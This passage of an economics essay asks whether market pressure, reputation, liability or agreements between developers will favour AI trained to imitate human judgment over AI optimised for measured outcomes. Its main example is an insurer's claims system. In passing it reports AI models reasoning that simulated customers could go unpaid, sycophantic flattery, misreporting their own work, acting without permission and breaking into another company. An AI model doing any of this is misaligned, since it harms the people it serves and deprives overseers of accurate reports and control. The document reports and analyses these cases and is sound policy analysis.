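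The models may also behave differently when real people stand to lose. Fable 5's written reasoning included the thought that it could leave customers unpaid because they were part of the simulation. There is little evidence from real businesses, and most of those businesses are unprofitable. Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which AI systems start businesses, lists ventures such as Santa Picked Up, with four sales and a loss of $177, and Same Day Funeral Programs, with two sales and a loss of $503.

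In March 2026, Andon Labs also gave a Claude model a real shop in San Francisco and $100,000. Five months later, $61,000 remained. 72news.ru's *Нейросеть Claude впервые уволила человека из магазина в США*, a Russian news report, attributes the decline to the model's leniency. An employee had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, and the model had told staff not to worry about lateness. It eventually dismissed him after a leading question from its creators. But the rent was $7,500 a month, according to Vedomosti's *ИИ научился увольнять* (2026), or $37,500 over five months. That is almost as much as the $39,000 decline, so a stricter manager might have done little better.

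### Why most employers don't pay by results

Most employees, even in competitive industries, earn a wage or salary with no direct link to a count of their output. If step 3 were true without exception, employers would instead pay people for whatever they could count. Some do, and sales staff often work on commission.

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom argued in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) that most jobs include some tasks that are easier to measure than others, and that a bonus for the measurable ones draws effort away from the rest. A school that paid teachers by their pupils' test scores, for instance, might get higher scores but less attention to curiosity or clear writing. If the neglected work is valuable enough, the employer does better with a weak bonus or none.

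In a simple version of their model, an employee has one measured task and one unmeasured task, and does some of each even for a flat wage. The bonus per unit of measured output that gives the best overall result is

b = (B₁ − sB₂) / (1 + rσ²k).

B₁ is the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ is the value of a little more effort on the unmeasured task. The number s is how much unmeasured effort the employee gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. In the denominator, r is the employee's dislike of risk, σ² is the amount of luck in the measurement, and k reflects how quickly extra effort becomes harder to obtain. Tying pay to luck is expensive when employees dislike risk, which is another reason for a smaller bonus.

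Suppose a unit of extra speed from an adjuster is worth $10 to the insurer and a unit of extra care is worth $12. If the adjuster gives up half a unit of care for each unit of speed, the numerator is $4, so some bonus for speed makes sense. If the adjuster gives up five-sixths of a unit, the numerator is zero and a flat salary is best. If the adjuster gives up more than that, the insurer should charge its adjusters for speed.

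This is a serious objection to step 3 because the insurer's managers can reach the right decision without measuring care, if they know that care matters and that a bonus for speed would reduce it. Similarly, a manager who understood how training on cost works could reject it without seeing a wrongful refusal.

Developers who train AI with a KL penalty also set something like a piece rate when they choose the penalty's weight, β. A small β makes the reward count for more, like a large bonus. A very large β is like a flat salary, and the system keeps behaving like the adjusters it copied. On this reading, Holmström and Milgrom's result is an argument for buying imitation-based AI, or something close to it, whenever buyers value work they can't measure.

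Parts of their model don't apply to AI systems. An AI system needs no extra pay for bearing risk, and developers can average out bad luck in the measurements by running more attempts, which removes one reason for weak incentives. An AI system also has less need to choose between speed and care, since it can read a long file closely in seconds. This would lower s for ordinary work, but it doesn't help with wrongful refusals, which save money however carefully the system has read the file.

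People also bring to their jobs a resistance to incentives. An adjuster with a bonus for low costs may still balk at refusing a claim she knows is valid. An AI system that began by copying her reluctance can gradually lose it, because outcome training changes the system's habits. The insurer could undo the damage by restoring an earlier copy of the system, which it can't do with an adjuster who has grown cynical, but it would have to notice the damage first.

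The common use of salaries is also weaker evidence than it looks. Employers have other reasons for paying them, including the difficulty of separating one person's contribution from everyone else's. They also supervise salaried staff without relying on counts. A manager who overhears a claims adjuster being rude to a claimant can consider it at the next promotion, but few managers will observe much of what an AI system does across a million claims a year.

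The largest difference is who values the unmeasured work. B₂ is the value of care to the insurer, which may be much less than its value to claimants. If the $12 is the value of care to everyone combined and the insurer gets only a tenth of it, B₂ is $1.20. With s still at five-sixths, the top of the fraction rises from zero to $9, and the best incentive for speed under the theory is almost as strong as it would be if care didn't matter.

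Holmström and Milgrom's argument therefore supports imitation most strongly where the buyer bears the long-term consequences. A company that uses AI to maintain its own software will eventually suffer if the code passes today's tests but is impossible to change next year, so it has good reason not to train on the tests alone. An insurer whose customers stay for decades is in a similar position, at least if those customers hear how it treats people who make claims. An insurer whose customers look for the cheapest policy every January has much less to lose by treating claimants badly.

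## Do customers and reputation reward human-like judgment?

An insurer can have a reason to handle claims well even if it has no measure of fairness and its accounts show only the cost per claim. Customers who feel cheated complain, warn their friends and buy their next policy elsewhere. If customers recognise good judgment in time, the insurer might keep the system that imitates experienced adjusters and accept the extra $2 a claim. Reputation would then raise w, the share of the unmeasured difference that the buyer notices and pays for.

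### When honesty pays

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when the threat of losing customers is enough by itself to make sellers keep their promises. They assumed that no court enforces promises, that managers care only about money and that customers can't judge a product until they have used it. A seller can therefore deliver something worse than it promised and keep the money it saves. But customers tell one another, and from then on nobody buys a product from that seller unless they can check the product's quality first.

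Let p be the profit per period that a seller makes by keeping its promises, over and above what its money and staff could earn elsewhere. Let g be the extra profit from one period of cheating, and r the interest rate per period. The honest seller's future profits are worth p/r today, while the cheat gets (p + g)/(1 + r) and then nothing. Honesty pays when the first is larger, which simplifies to

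p/r > g.

At 5% interest, a seller that makes $1 a year from each customer should turn down any one-off gain of less than $20 per customer.

In a textbook competitive market, however, prices fall until p is zero. Cheating then always pays, even if every customer hears about it the next day. Good quality survives only if customers pay more than it costs to produce, and Klein and Leffler compare the extra to "protection money". Sensible customers would refuse a very low price, because a seller with no margin has no profit to lose by cheating. New firms that want a share of the margin can't win it by undercutting, so they spend on things that would become worthless if customers caught them cheating, such as advertising or a carpet cut to fit one shop.

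The reply looks strong for companies that sell AI. The relevant interest rate is the rate over the time between purchases, which is only about 0.4% for customers who pay monthly. At that rate, a month of cheating would have to earn a developer about 245 months' profit to be worthwhile. Klein and Leffler add that customers who feel cheated by one product may stop buying a company's other products too, and large AI developers sell many products under one name. People also pay more for reassurance when a mistake would do more harm. In the United States, unbranded products had 7% of the market for regular aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. A hospital might choose a trusted AI developer for the same reason.

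Insurance customers take longer to find out what they have bought. Suppose that cheating earns the insurer g a year until customers discover it n years later. The insurer then stops, but it permanently loses a share d of its yearly profit. Honesty pays when

d × p > g[(1 + r)ⁿ − 1].

If wrongful refusals account for $1 million of the insurer's $2 million saving and the interest rate is 5%, discovery has to cost the insurer at least these shares of its profit:

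| Years until discovery | If p is $10 million a year | If p is $1 million a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 5 | 2.8% | 28% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 63% |
| 20 | 16.5% | More than all of it |

An insurer with a comfortable margin should avoid wrongful refusals even if customers take twenty years to find out and five in six of them forgive it. An insurer with a thin margin has much less profit to protect. According to step 4 of the argument, competition should make margins thinner, so the same competition that favours the outcome-optimized system also weakens the main thing that might restrain it. A low price wouldn't warn customers in this case either, because a premium cut of 0.4% wouldn't look suspicious.

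### When the threat fails

People renew their home insurance every year but may make a serious claim only once or twice in their lives. Since the insurer handles a million claims a year, some customers are always finding out how it treats them. Their experience helps other people only if they talk about it and can tell that a refusal was wrong, which is often hard with a credence good like insurance. Klein and Leffler note that cheating also becomes more profitable when new customers arrive who haven't heard the bad news and old ones forget it.

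Reputation protects people who aren't customers even less. A driver whose car was hit by one of the insurer's policyholders has to claim from a company she didn't choose and can't leave. If the insurer wrongly refuses her claim and she never learns that the refusal was wrong, or nobody listens to her, d is close to zero and only a legal penalty could make refusing her expensive.

A company that is about to close has no future sales to lose. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows the closing date, the threat of losing sales fails in earlier periods too. Customers won't pay for quality in the last period, so the seller has nothing to protect in the period before it, and so on back to the present. The threat can still work if nobody is sure of the date. Even so, a young AI company that is running out of money may be less careful with its reputation than an insurer that expects to be around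 in fifty years.

The threat can also fail if a cheating firm can expand quickly. At 5% interest, Klein and Leffler's condition implies that the threat still works if the firm can increase its output by up to 20 times what it would have sold honestly. They expected most producers to stay well below this limit, because costs usually rise steeply when a factory tries to make much more. Their exception was money, which costs almost nothing to print. AI software is also nearly free to copy, but running the copies takes computing power, which limits how fast a misleading product can spread.

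The insurer's managers also don't know how many refusals are wrongful, so fear for the company's reputation will change their choice of system only if it first leads them to find out.

### Mistakes that are easy to see

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"* argues from history that people do look at what an optimizer recommends. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex method, a practical way to find the best solution to problems with linear equations and limits. He later used it to plan his own diet and told his wife to feed him whatever the computer prescribed. The first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. Dantzig took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he gave up and chose a common-sense diet.

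According to the essay, people normally try a new method on everything, quickly notice where it gives bad answers, and stop using it there. Computers became very good at arithmetic without making anyone forget about love or justice. Machine learning was already in wide use when the essay appeared in 2019, yet its author saw no particular evidence of the failure Christiano predicted.

This counts against any claim that people blindly follow a number, but anyone can see without an audit that 500 gallons of vinegar is a mistake. Dantzig also read the plan before anyone cooked from it, and he would have had to eat the result. The insurer's managers don't read most of the letters their system sends, and the claimants are the ones harmed by a bad letter.

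A slightly worse claims system is also hard to spot for statistical reasons. Suppose the system that imitates human adjusters wrongly refuses 2% of a certain kind of valid claim and the cost-cutting system refuses 3.3%, as in the earlier example of a fairly strong KL penalty. Each wrongful refusal looks like those human adjusters have always made. By the usual statistical standards, an auditor would need about 2,400 valid claims from each system to detect the difference reliably. Reopening all 4,800 files at $50 each would cost about $240,000. The insurer could easily afford that out of a $2 million saving, but a small rise in refusals gives no one a reason to order the audit.

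On Friday, 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

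Before OpenAI released the update, its automated evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they had no figures to support this, and OpenAI went with the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. It also suspected that a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had helped weaken the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check.

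The testers' unease is good evidence that human judgment can catch what measurements miss. OpenAI promised to block future launches over such concerns even when user trials look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. It is much less clear that the market rewarded good judgment. The trial users had approved of the update, which fits the taste for flattery described earlier. OpenAI lists user feedback among the signals it examined over the weekend, but it doesn't mention lost subscriptions. The model it restored had also been trained with reinforcement learning, so the episode didn't favor imitation-based AI. Users and staff noticed the flattery within days because there was so much of it, and the update might well have stayed if there had been half as much.

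### Measuring for longer

Some harm builds up too slowly to notice in a weekend but eventually reaches the company. People who see poor advertisements on Google's search pages gradually become less willing to click on any advertisement, an effect Google's researchers call ads blindness. A company usually tests a change by comparing users who see it with users who don't for a few days or weeks. Showing more advertisements may look like an easy way to make more money in such a short test.

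Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) measured the slower effect in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. They changed the advertisements for one group of users, usually for about three months, and then showed both groups the same ones again. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned during those months. They also tracked the learning as it happened by comparing the long-term group with a different random set of users each day, who saw the same changed advertisements but had no time to get used to them. In ten such experiments, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level and settled there.

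Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) found in *Focus on the Long-Term* that seeing or clicking on relevant advertisements that led to good web pages made users more willing to click on advertisements later, while poor ones made them less willing. In 2011 Google began to give more weight, when ranking advertisements, to whether people were satisfied after clicking. It also cut the number of advertisements in its mobile search results by about half over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues describe as good for both users and the business.

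Google's customers did punish poor quality here, and the company responded by improving the score it uses to judge new experiments. The researchers used their results to predict long-term effects from things they could measure quickly, and made those predictions part of the score. A system trained by trial and error can raise that score as well as any other. Users gained from the change, but it would have given no advantage to a system that imitated people.

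The new score also counts harm only if it changes how people click. If an advertisement leads someone to take out a bad loan but they remain just as willing to click on the next ad, Google loses nothing by showing it.

Few companies could repeat the study. Each experiment gave the researchers only one data point, and they found it strange to have so little data at Google. Someone can make hundreds of searches in three months, but an insurer that wanted to know how wrongly refusing a claim affects a customer's loyalty might wait years for that customer's second claim. By then it would have replaced the system it was testing.

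### Bringing people back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, seems to offer more direct evidence that customers want human judgment. In early 2024 it said its customer-service chatbot was doing the work of about 700 people. It expected the chatbot to add about $40 million to its annual profit, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire*. In 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that focusing so heavily on cost had lowered the quality of its service. Klarna began hiring people for customer service again.

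The chatbot had handled routine questions well but did poorly on problems that needed judgment or empathy. Klarna's users pay through it often and have other ways to pay, so concern for its reputation should restrain it more than it would a home insurer. Dissatisfied customers therefore seem a plausible reason for the change, although Siemiatkowski's admission was about quality and the reports don't include the number of customers who left.

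Klarna's new programme began with only two people, who worked remotely and logged in when needed, according to Mezha.Media's Ukrainian news report *Шведська фінтех-компанія Klarna заявляла, що ШІ замінить службу підтримки*. The company still expected its total workforce to fall from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski predicted that it would be below 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*. He expected to keep the employees who manage relationships with large retailers such as Nike and Shein. Losing these customers would cost Klarna the most, so the theory predicts that they would be the last to lose their human contacts.

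Klarna also kept expanding its use of AI. In a November 2026 press release, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, it announced an assistant that shops, returns goods and books restaurants for customers.

Siemiatkowski's second reason for hiring people was that Klarna's brand benefits when customers know they can reach a person. Customers can value that option even if they never use it, and a company can offer it while a chatbot handles most cases. Klarna was also choosing between a chatbot and people, so its choice provides little evidence about how customers would choose between a chatbot trained to imitate good agents and one trained to close cases cheaply.

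Other employers have had similar regrets. In a survey by the recruitment firm Robert Half, 32% of 2,000 American hiring managers said that their organisation had cut a job mainly because of AI or automation and later refilled it. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* reports that 40% of these managers blamed the loss of knowledge or context that AI could not replace. Another 38% said the work had needed more human oversight than they expected, and 35% said productivity had risen less than they hoped. Of these reasons, the loss of knowledge or context comes closest to a demand for judgment.

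Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years after its AI tools for quality control fell short of expectations. Ford could tell from its existing figures that it needed the engineers, because defects in cars eventually lead to repairs and warranty claims, which manufacturers count carefully, whereas wrongly refused insurance claims don't produce a similar count.

### Holding a product back

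On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, according to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. But it was less honest than the previous version about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to go ahead without asking the user's permission or to use outside tools when that might be unsafe.

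OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and avoiding "laziness", by which she meant giving up when the work gets difficult. A model that stops to ask will finish fewer tasks by itself, and a buyer who counts finished tasks will rank it lower. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness, but OpenAI still held it back, giving up some measured performance, at least for a while, to avoid selling a model it didn't trust.

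No customer had used the model, so OpenAI was not responding to customers' rewards or punishment. It may have been protecting its reputation in advance, as Klein and Leffler would expect. An agent that oversteps its instructions will probably annoy its users eventually. False reports about its own work are harder for users to detect, and OpenAI looked for this fault even though many buyers would have missed it. Of these cases, this one probably best supports the view that a developer will protect quality before its customers can see the difference.

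OpenAI had other reasons to be careful, though. Its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and journalists were watching it closely. In Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, Jain said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company too, but has an "extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. A company under less scrutiny, whose model had a less obvious fault, might release it.

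The sacrifice was also short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new model beat the most powerful version of Anthropic's Fable on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. Weak results on honesty and scope had delayed a product, and then OpenAI returned to competing on measured performance. It had enforced a minimum standard of reliability, which an outcome-optimized model can meet without making decisions as a person would.

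### A human manner

Bloomberg also mentions OpenAI's claim that documents written by GPT-6.2 Astra "read less like AI". Customers may well pay for that, but it concerns the model's manner rather than its judgment. An AI system with a human-like manner sounds like a person, perhaps because it is warm, informal or quick to apologise, whereas one with human-like judgment decides as a thoughtful person would. For instance, it might phone a claimant about a missing receipt when the rules would allow it to refuse the claim.

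A customer can rate a system's manner as soon as the reply arrives, so developers can improve it by trial and error, without any imitation beyond the text prediction that nearly all language models start with. Judgment is harder to rate because it depends on facts the customer may never see. Suppose one claimant receives a kind letter refusing a valid claim, and another receives a curt letter refusing an invalid one. If neither knows whether the decision was right, the first may well give the higher rating. A system trained on these ratings would learn to write kinder letters without making fairer decisions.

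This makes it harder for an imitation-based system to win customers by seeming human. People often take a considerate tone as a sign of considerate treatment. Among human adjusters it may be a fairly good sign, since someone who writes a kind letter has usually also thought about the claim. Outcome training can produce the tone without that thought. A system that imitates good adjusters would copy both, but its letters might look no better than an outcome-trained system's, and possibly worse, because real adjusters are sometimes tired and abrupt.

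Customers who want good judgment therefore need evidence about the decisions an insurer makes. The insurer could pay independent adjusters to reopen a random sample of refusals each year and publish the share the adjusters would have paid. A fair insurer could then charge a little more and explain why. However, its rivals could train their own systems to lower their published share. Claimants would be better off, but the system that copied experienced adjusters would remain competitive only if it made fewer wrongful refusals than systems trained to avoid them.

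## Can law or agreement remove the advantage?

Customers can't punish wrongful refusals they never find out about, but a court can order an insurer to open its files, and a legislature can make every insurer bear the same costs. Either could eliminate the $2-a-claim advantage that makes the outcome-optimized system attractive. Developers could also agree to limit how much outcome training they do.

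### What a lawsuit has to cost

Suppose the outcome-optimized system saves the insurer S = $2 million a year, and each year of use carries a probability p of a judgment of L = $50 million for wrongful refusals. The expected annual cost of a judgment is pL, so the advantage disappears when p is above S/L, which is 4%.

Delay raises this threshold, because money costs a company less today if it doesn't have to pay for years. So does a shortage of money, because a company can't pay out more than it has. If payment comes t years later, the company discounts it at a yearly rate r, and it can pay at most A, the threshold becomes

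p = S(1 + r)ᵗ / min(L, A).

These are the thresholds at a discount rate of 15%:

| Most the insurer can pay | Payment at once | Payment after five years |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4% | 8% |
| $20 million | 10% | 20% |

A rate of 15% is high for an insurer. At a rate of 5%, a five-year delay raises the first threshold to only 5.1%. A high rate and a small bank balance are more typical of a young AI developer, so the threat of a lawsuit may have the least effect on the companies that build the systems.

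The probability p is the extra risk that comes with the outcome-optimized system, since claimants can also sue over a copied adjuster's mistakes.

The insurer could also keep the cost-cutting system and stop it from refusing valid claims. Suppose that wrongful refusals account for half of the $2 million, and that a $240,000 annual audit can prevent them. The insurer then saves $760,000 with no extra legal risk. This is better than risking a judgment once p is above about 2.5%, and better than buying the imitation-based system whatever p is. Liability could therefore protect claimants very well without leading the insurer to buy the imitation-based system.

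### Requiring a person to decide

Some laws directly require human judgment. Under California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, health insurers may use AI to review requests for treatment, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse a request as medically unnecessary. The software must use the patient's medical history and can't rely only on group data.

A lawsuit over software called nH Predict shows what such a law is meant to prevent. Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, fractured his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped, and his family paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate sued in November 2023. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the industry, reports that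 nH Predict compares a patient with about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. In 2023, naviHealth, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that built the software, set a target of keeping stays within 1% of the estimate, and staff who missed the target risked discipline.

On this description, nH Predict is closer to imitation than to outcome training, because it predicts from the records of earlier patients. The pressure came from managers who turned its prediction into a target. 1% of a 20-day estimate is about five hours. A system that only predicts from what happened to other people can evidently do the same sort of harm as one trained to cut costs, if its owner holds staff to the prediction.

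The plaintiffs allege that about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Out of 1,000 refusals, two patients would appeal and the insurer would have to pay for about 1.8 of them. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 90% can't be taken as the error rate for all refusals. But even if only 100 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong, each successful appeal would have to cost the insurer about 55 times the price of the care to cancel what it saved from those wrong refusals. A class action could come closer to cancelling those savings by letting patients who never appealed recover money too.

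The lawsuit has moved slowly. In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs pursue their claim that UnitedHealth had broken its own contracts. In March 2026, a magistrate judge ordered the company to disclose how naviHealth built nH Predict and whether it meant the software to replace doctors. By October 2026, almost three years after the estate sued, the court had not certified a class or ruled on whether the refusals were lawful.

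A human signature may not guarantee human review either. Cigna faces a separate lawsuit over a system called PxDx, which allegedly let its doctors refuse claims in batches at about one a second. Hoff reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (2026) that patients asked the court in October 2026 to approve a class of 3 million people. If the allegation is true, doctors formally made each decision but could not have read the files.

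Suppose the insurer in the running example refuses 50,000 claims a year, and a similar law required an adjuster to approve each refusal. At $60 an hour, spending ten minutes on each file would cost $500,000, a quarter of what the system saves. Spending one second on each would cost about $830. A law that doesn't specify how carefully the adjuster must look therefore leaves the competitive gap almost unchanged.

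One of two relevant European Union laws is the revised Product Liability Directive, which EU countries have to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person can claim compensation for a defect without proving that the manufacturer was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the technology is too complicated for the victim to prove one. This should make p larger for a developer whose system injures people or damages their property. The directive would not help a homeowner whose insurer wrongly refuses a claim, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses.

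The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that a person can understand, override and stop them. This requirement was due to apply to most such systems from August 2026, but a change to the law in July postponed it to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act's list of high-risk uses includes setting prices for life and health insurance, but not handling home insurance claims. For now, a European insurer could buy the cost-cutting system even if it doesn't meet this requirement, and a system that handles home insurance claims might never have to meet it.

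### Rents set by software

The American company RealPage sells software that uses market data to recommend profit-maximising rents to landlords. In late 2022 and early 2023, renters filed class actions against RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators, as Strupp reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). They alleged that the software helped landlords collude. The Justice Department brought its own case in August 2024.

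A landlord who sets rents alone could lose tenants to the building next door by raising them. If one program chooses the rents that earn the most for both buildings together, it can raise rents in both, because tenants who leave one are likely to end up in the other. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), estimated that this kind of pricing cost tenants in the affected apartments $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, for a total of $3.8 billion in 2023.

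The estimate depends on a model of what landlords would have charged independently and assumes that actual rents reflected coordination. The council belonged to the same administration that was suing RealPage, though it said its analysis was independent of the lawsuit. RealPage called the assumptions flawed, according to Axios' *Landlords' expensive software drives up cost for Richmond renters* (2025).

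No court in these cases has decided whether the landlords fixed prices. The federal settlement with RealPage included no financial penalty or finding of wrongdoing, according to Baker McKenzie's *Department of Justice Reaches Proposed Settlement with RealPage*. A judge approved it in May 2026, according to Dixon's *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit* (2026). The renters' settlements received final approval that October. They created a $359,925,000 fund for people who paid rent on these properties between October 2018 and November 2025, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

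If the council's estimate is roughly right, the fund is worth about five weeks of the extra rent that tenants paid in 2023. The delay also helped the landlords. At a 15% discount rate, a dollar collected in October 2018 and repaid eight years later would cost a landlord only 33 cents in 2018 money.

The federal settlement did more to change the software. Under the terms the Justice Department announced in November 2025, RealPage can't use competitors' private data when it recommends rents, and it can train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old. It also has to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts, and accept a monitor for three years, according to Reuters' *Realpage agrees to limit data collecting* (2025).

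This is a rare legal limit on how a company trains a model, but it applies only to the data, not the goal. RealPage could still use permitted data to train its software to find whatever rent earns each landlord the most.

In this case, a law that only required a person to approve each rent would probably have changed very little. Landlords were already free to reject the recommended rents, but according to the Justice Department's complaint, RealPage pressed them to accept recommendations automatically, and anyone who refused one had to enter a business reason separately for each floor plan.

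### Feeds ranked by engagement

Social media companies use algorithms to choose what each person sees, and they quickly learn from clicks and viewing time which choices keep people on the app. US states, school districts and families have filed thousands of lawsuits alleging that Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap designed their platforms to hook young people. The companies deny it. Section 230, a federal law, protects them from many claims about what their users post, so the plaintiffs have mostly challenged the apps' design, including infinite scroll and autoplay.

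In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google negligent in the case of a young woman with depression and anxiety, and ordered Meta to pay $4.2 million and Google $1.8 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026), and both companies have appealed. Young people and their families have filed more than 3,300 such lawsuits in California's state courts, according to Cyprus Mail's *Social media giants face thousands of US lawsuits* (2026). If every one ended in the same total award, the companies would owe about $20 billion. That is very unlikely, but even a small chance of it gives them a reason to settle. Snap's settlement ended the second Los Angeles trial in November, during jury selection.

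The states' case against Meta moved at about the same speed as the one against RealPage. The states began investigating in 2021, sued in 2023 and went to trial in August 2026. Soon after the trial began, Meta agreed to pay up to about $18 billion over ten years, while denying wrongdoing. In *Meta's $17 billion teen safety settlement is really a 1% tax* (2026), technology policy scholar Carolina Rossini calculated that this was roughly 1% of the revenue Meta expects over the same period.

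About $12.7 billion of the money is guaranteed. Meta's revenue in 2025 was $201 billion, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Meta settles teen social media addiction suit with US states*, so the guaranteed part equals about 23 days of revenue. If Meta pays in equal yearly instalments, a 15% discount rate would halve the cost again. Comparing the penalty with revenue makes it look smaller than it is, because revenue isn't profit and most of it presumably came from adults. Nobody outside Meta knows how much it earned by keeping teenagers scrolling.

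New Mexico, which stayed out of the settlement, won a much larger penalty. In October 2026 a judge there ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, about an eighth of its 2025 revenue, after a jury found that it had misled consumers about how it handles data privacy. Meta will appeal. If the penalty stands, it will show that a court can impose a penalty that even a very large company must take seriously. But a company can stop making false statements about privacy without changing how it ranks posts.

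The settlement gives teenagers in the participating states a default limit of two hours a day, which only a parent can lift. Meta will also block the apps overnight and hide the number of likes. But it can keep ranking posts by algorithm unless a teenager chooses a feed that isn't personalised or a parent makes that feed the default. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, objected in *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) that Meta could still use behavioural data to work out how to keep users on the app.

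Under an unusual clause in Meta's settlement, about $5 billion of the money is due only if YouTube, TikTok and Snap adopt similar measures and the larger platforms agree to comparable payments, according to The Star's *What Meta agreed to in US teen safety settlement* (2026). Meta's daily limit and overnight block last for five years, and become stricter and run for ten only if YouTube and TikTok join. Rossini notes that if the restrictions make Meta's apps less profitable, Meta clearly benefits if its rivals accept them too. Meta agreed to these terms, which suggests it would rather pay another $5 billion than be the only company with a two-hour limit.

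YouTube may be moving in the same direction. In November 2026 it agreed in principle to pay school districts about $3 billion and add safeguards for teenagers, according to CNA's *YouTube nears $3 billion settlement with US school districts over addiction claims*. The deal wasn't final and depended on most of the districts signing.

### Agreements between developers

AI developers are in a similar position to Meta. Each might be willing to give up some measured performance if its rivals did the same. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the problem as a race to build the first very powerful AI.

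In their model, each of n teams has a capability somewhere between 0 and μ, with all values equally likely. Each team chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1, which it has to subtract from its capability. The team with the highest remaining score wins, and its AI avoids disaster with probability s. A team values winning safely at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team chooses

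s = μ/(ne),

or complete safety if this is more than 1.

When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams each choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. If the five teams were half as hostile to one another, the chance would fall to 60%.

The model also implies that publishing teams' capabilities can make a race more dangerous, unless something limits how the teams respond. If all capabilities are public, the leading team chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team. Choosing more safety would tempt the second team to cut its own and overtake. With two teams, and μ and e still at 1, the average lead is one third, so the average chance of disaster is 67% instead of 50%.

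These percentages don't apply here, because few markets have a single winner and the insurer can change its software supplier next year. But a developer choosing the KL penalty's weight, β, faces the same kind of trade-off. It can set a high β with less risk of being overtaken when its nearest rival is far behind.

Anthropic's policy on pausing changed in this way. The company had promised to stop developing more powerful models if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped the promise in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In the model's terms, Anthropic would now choose that much safety only when Δ was large. This is fairly strong evidence for the competitive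 pressure in step 4, because Anthropic had made the promise publicly and could expect criticism for breaking it.

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) examine when companies need such agreements. Markets can make them unnecessary if buyers know how safe a product is and care about the harm it does. Liability can be enough if victims can trace the harm to the company and the company can pay for it. Regulation can be enough if officials understand the technology well enough to set sensible standards and enforce them. If all three fall short, each developer may do better by cutting corners on safety, even though all would prefer that nobody did.

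"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" argues that developers are more likely to cooperate when they trust one another, gain a lot from mutual cooperation and would all suffer if everyone cheated. It also helps if a developer loses little when a rival cheats and gains little by cheating itself.

A made-up example with two developers shows how these conditions work together. If both keep an agreement to limit outcome training, each earns 10. If one breaks it, that developer earns 12 and the other earns 1. If both break it, each earns 5. Each developer earns more by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both keep it than if both break it.

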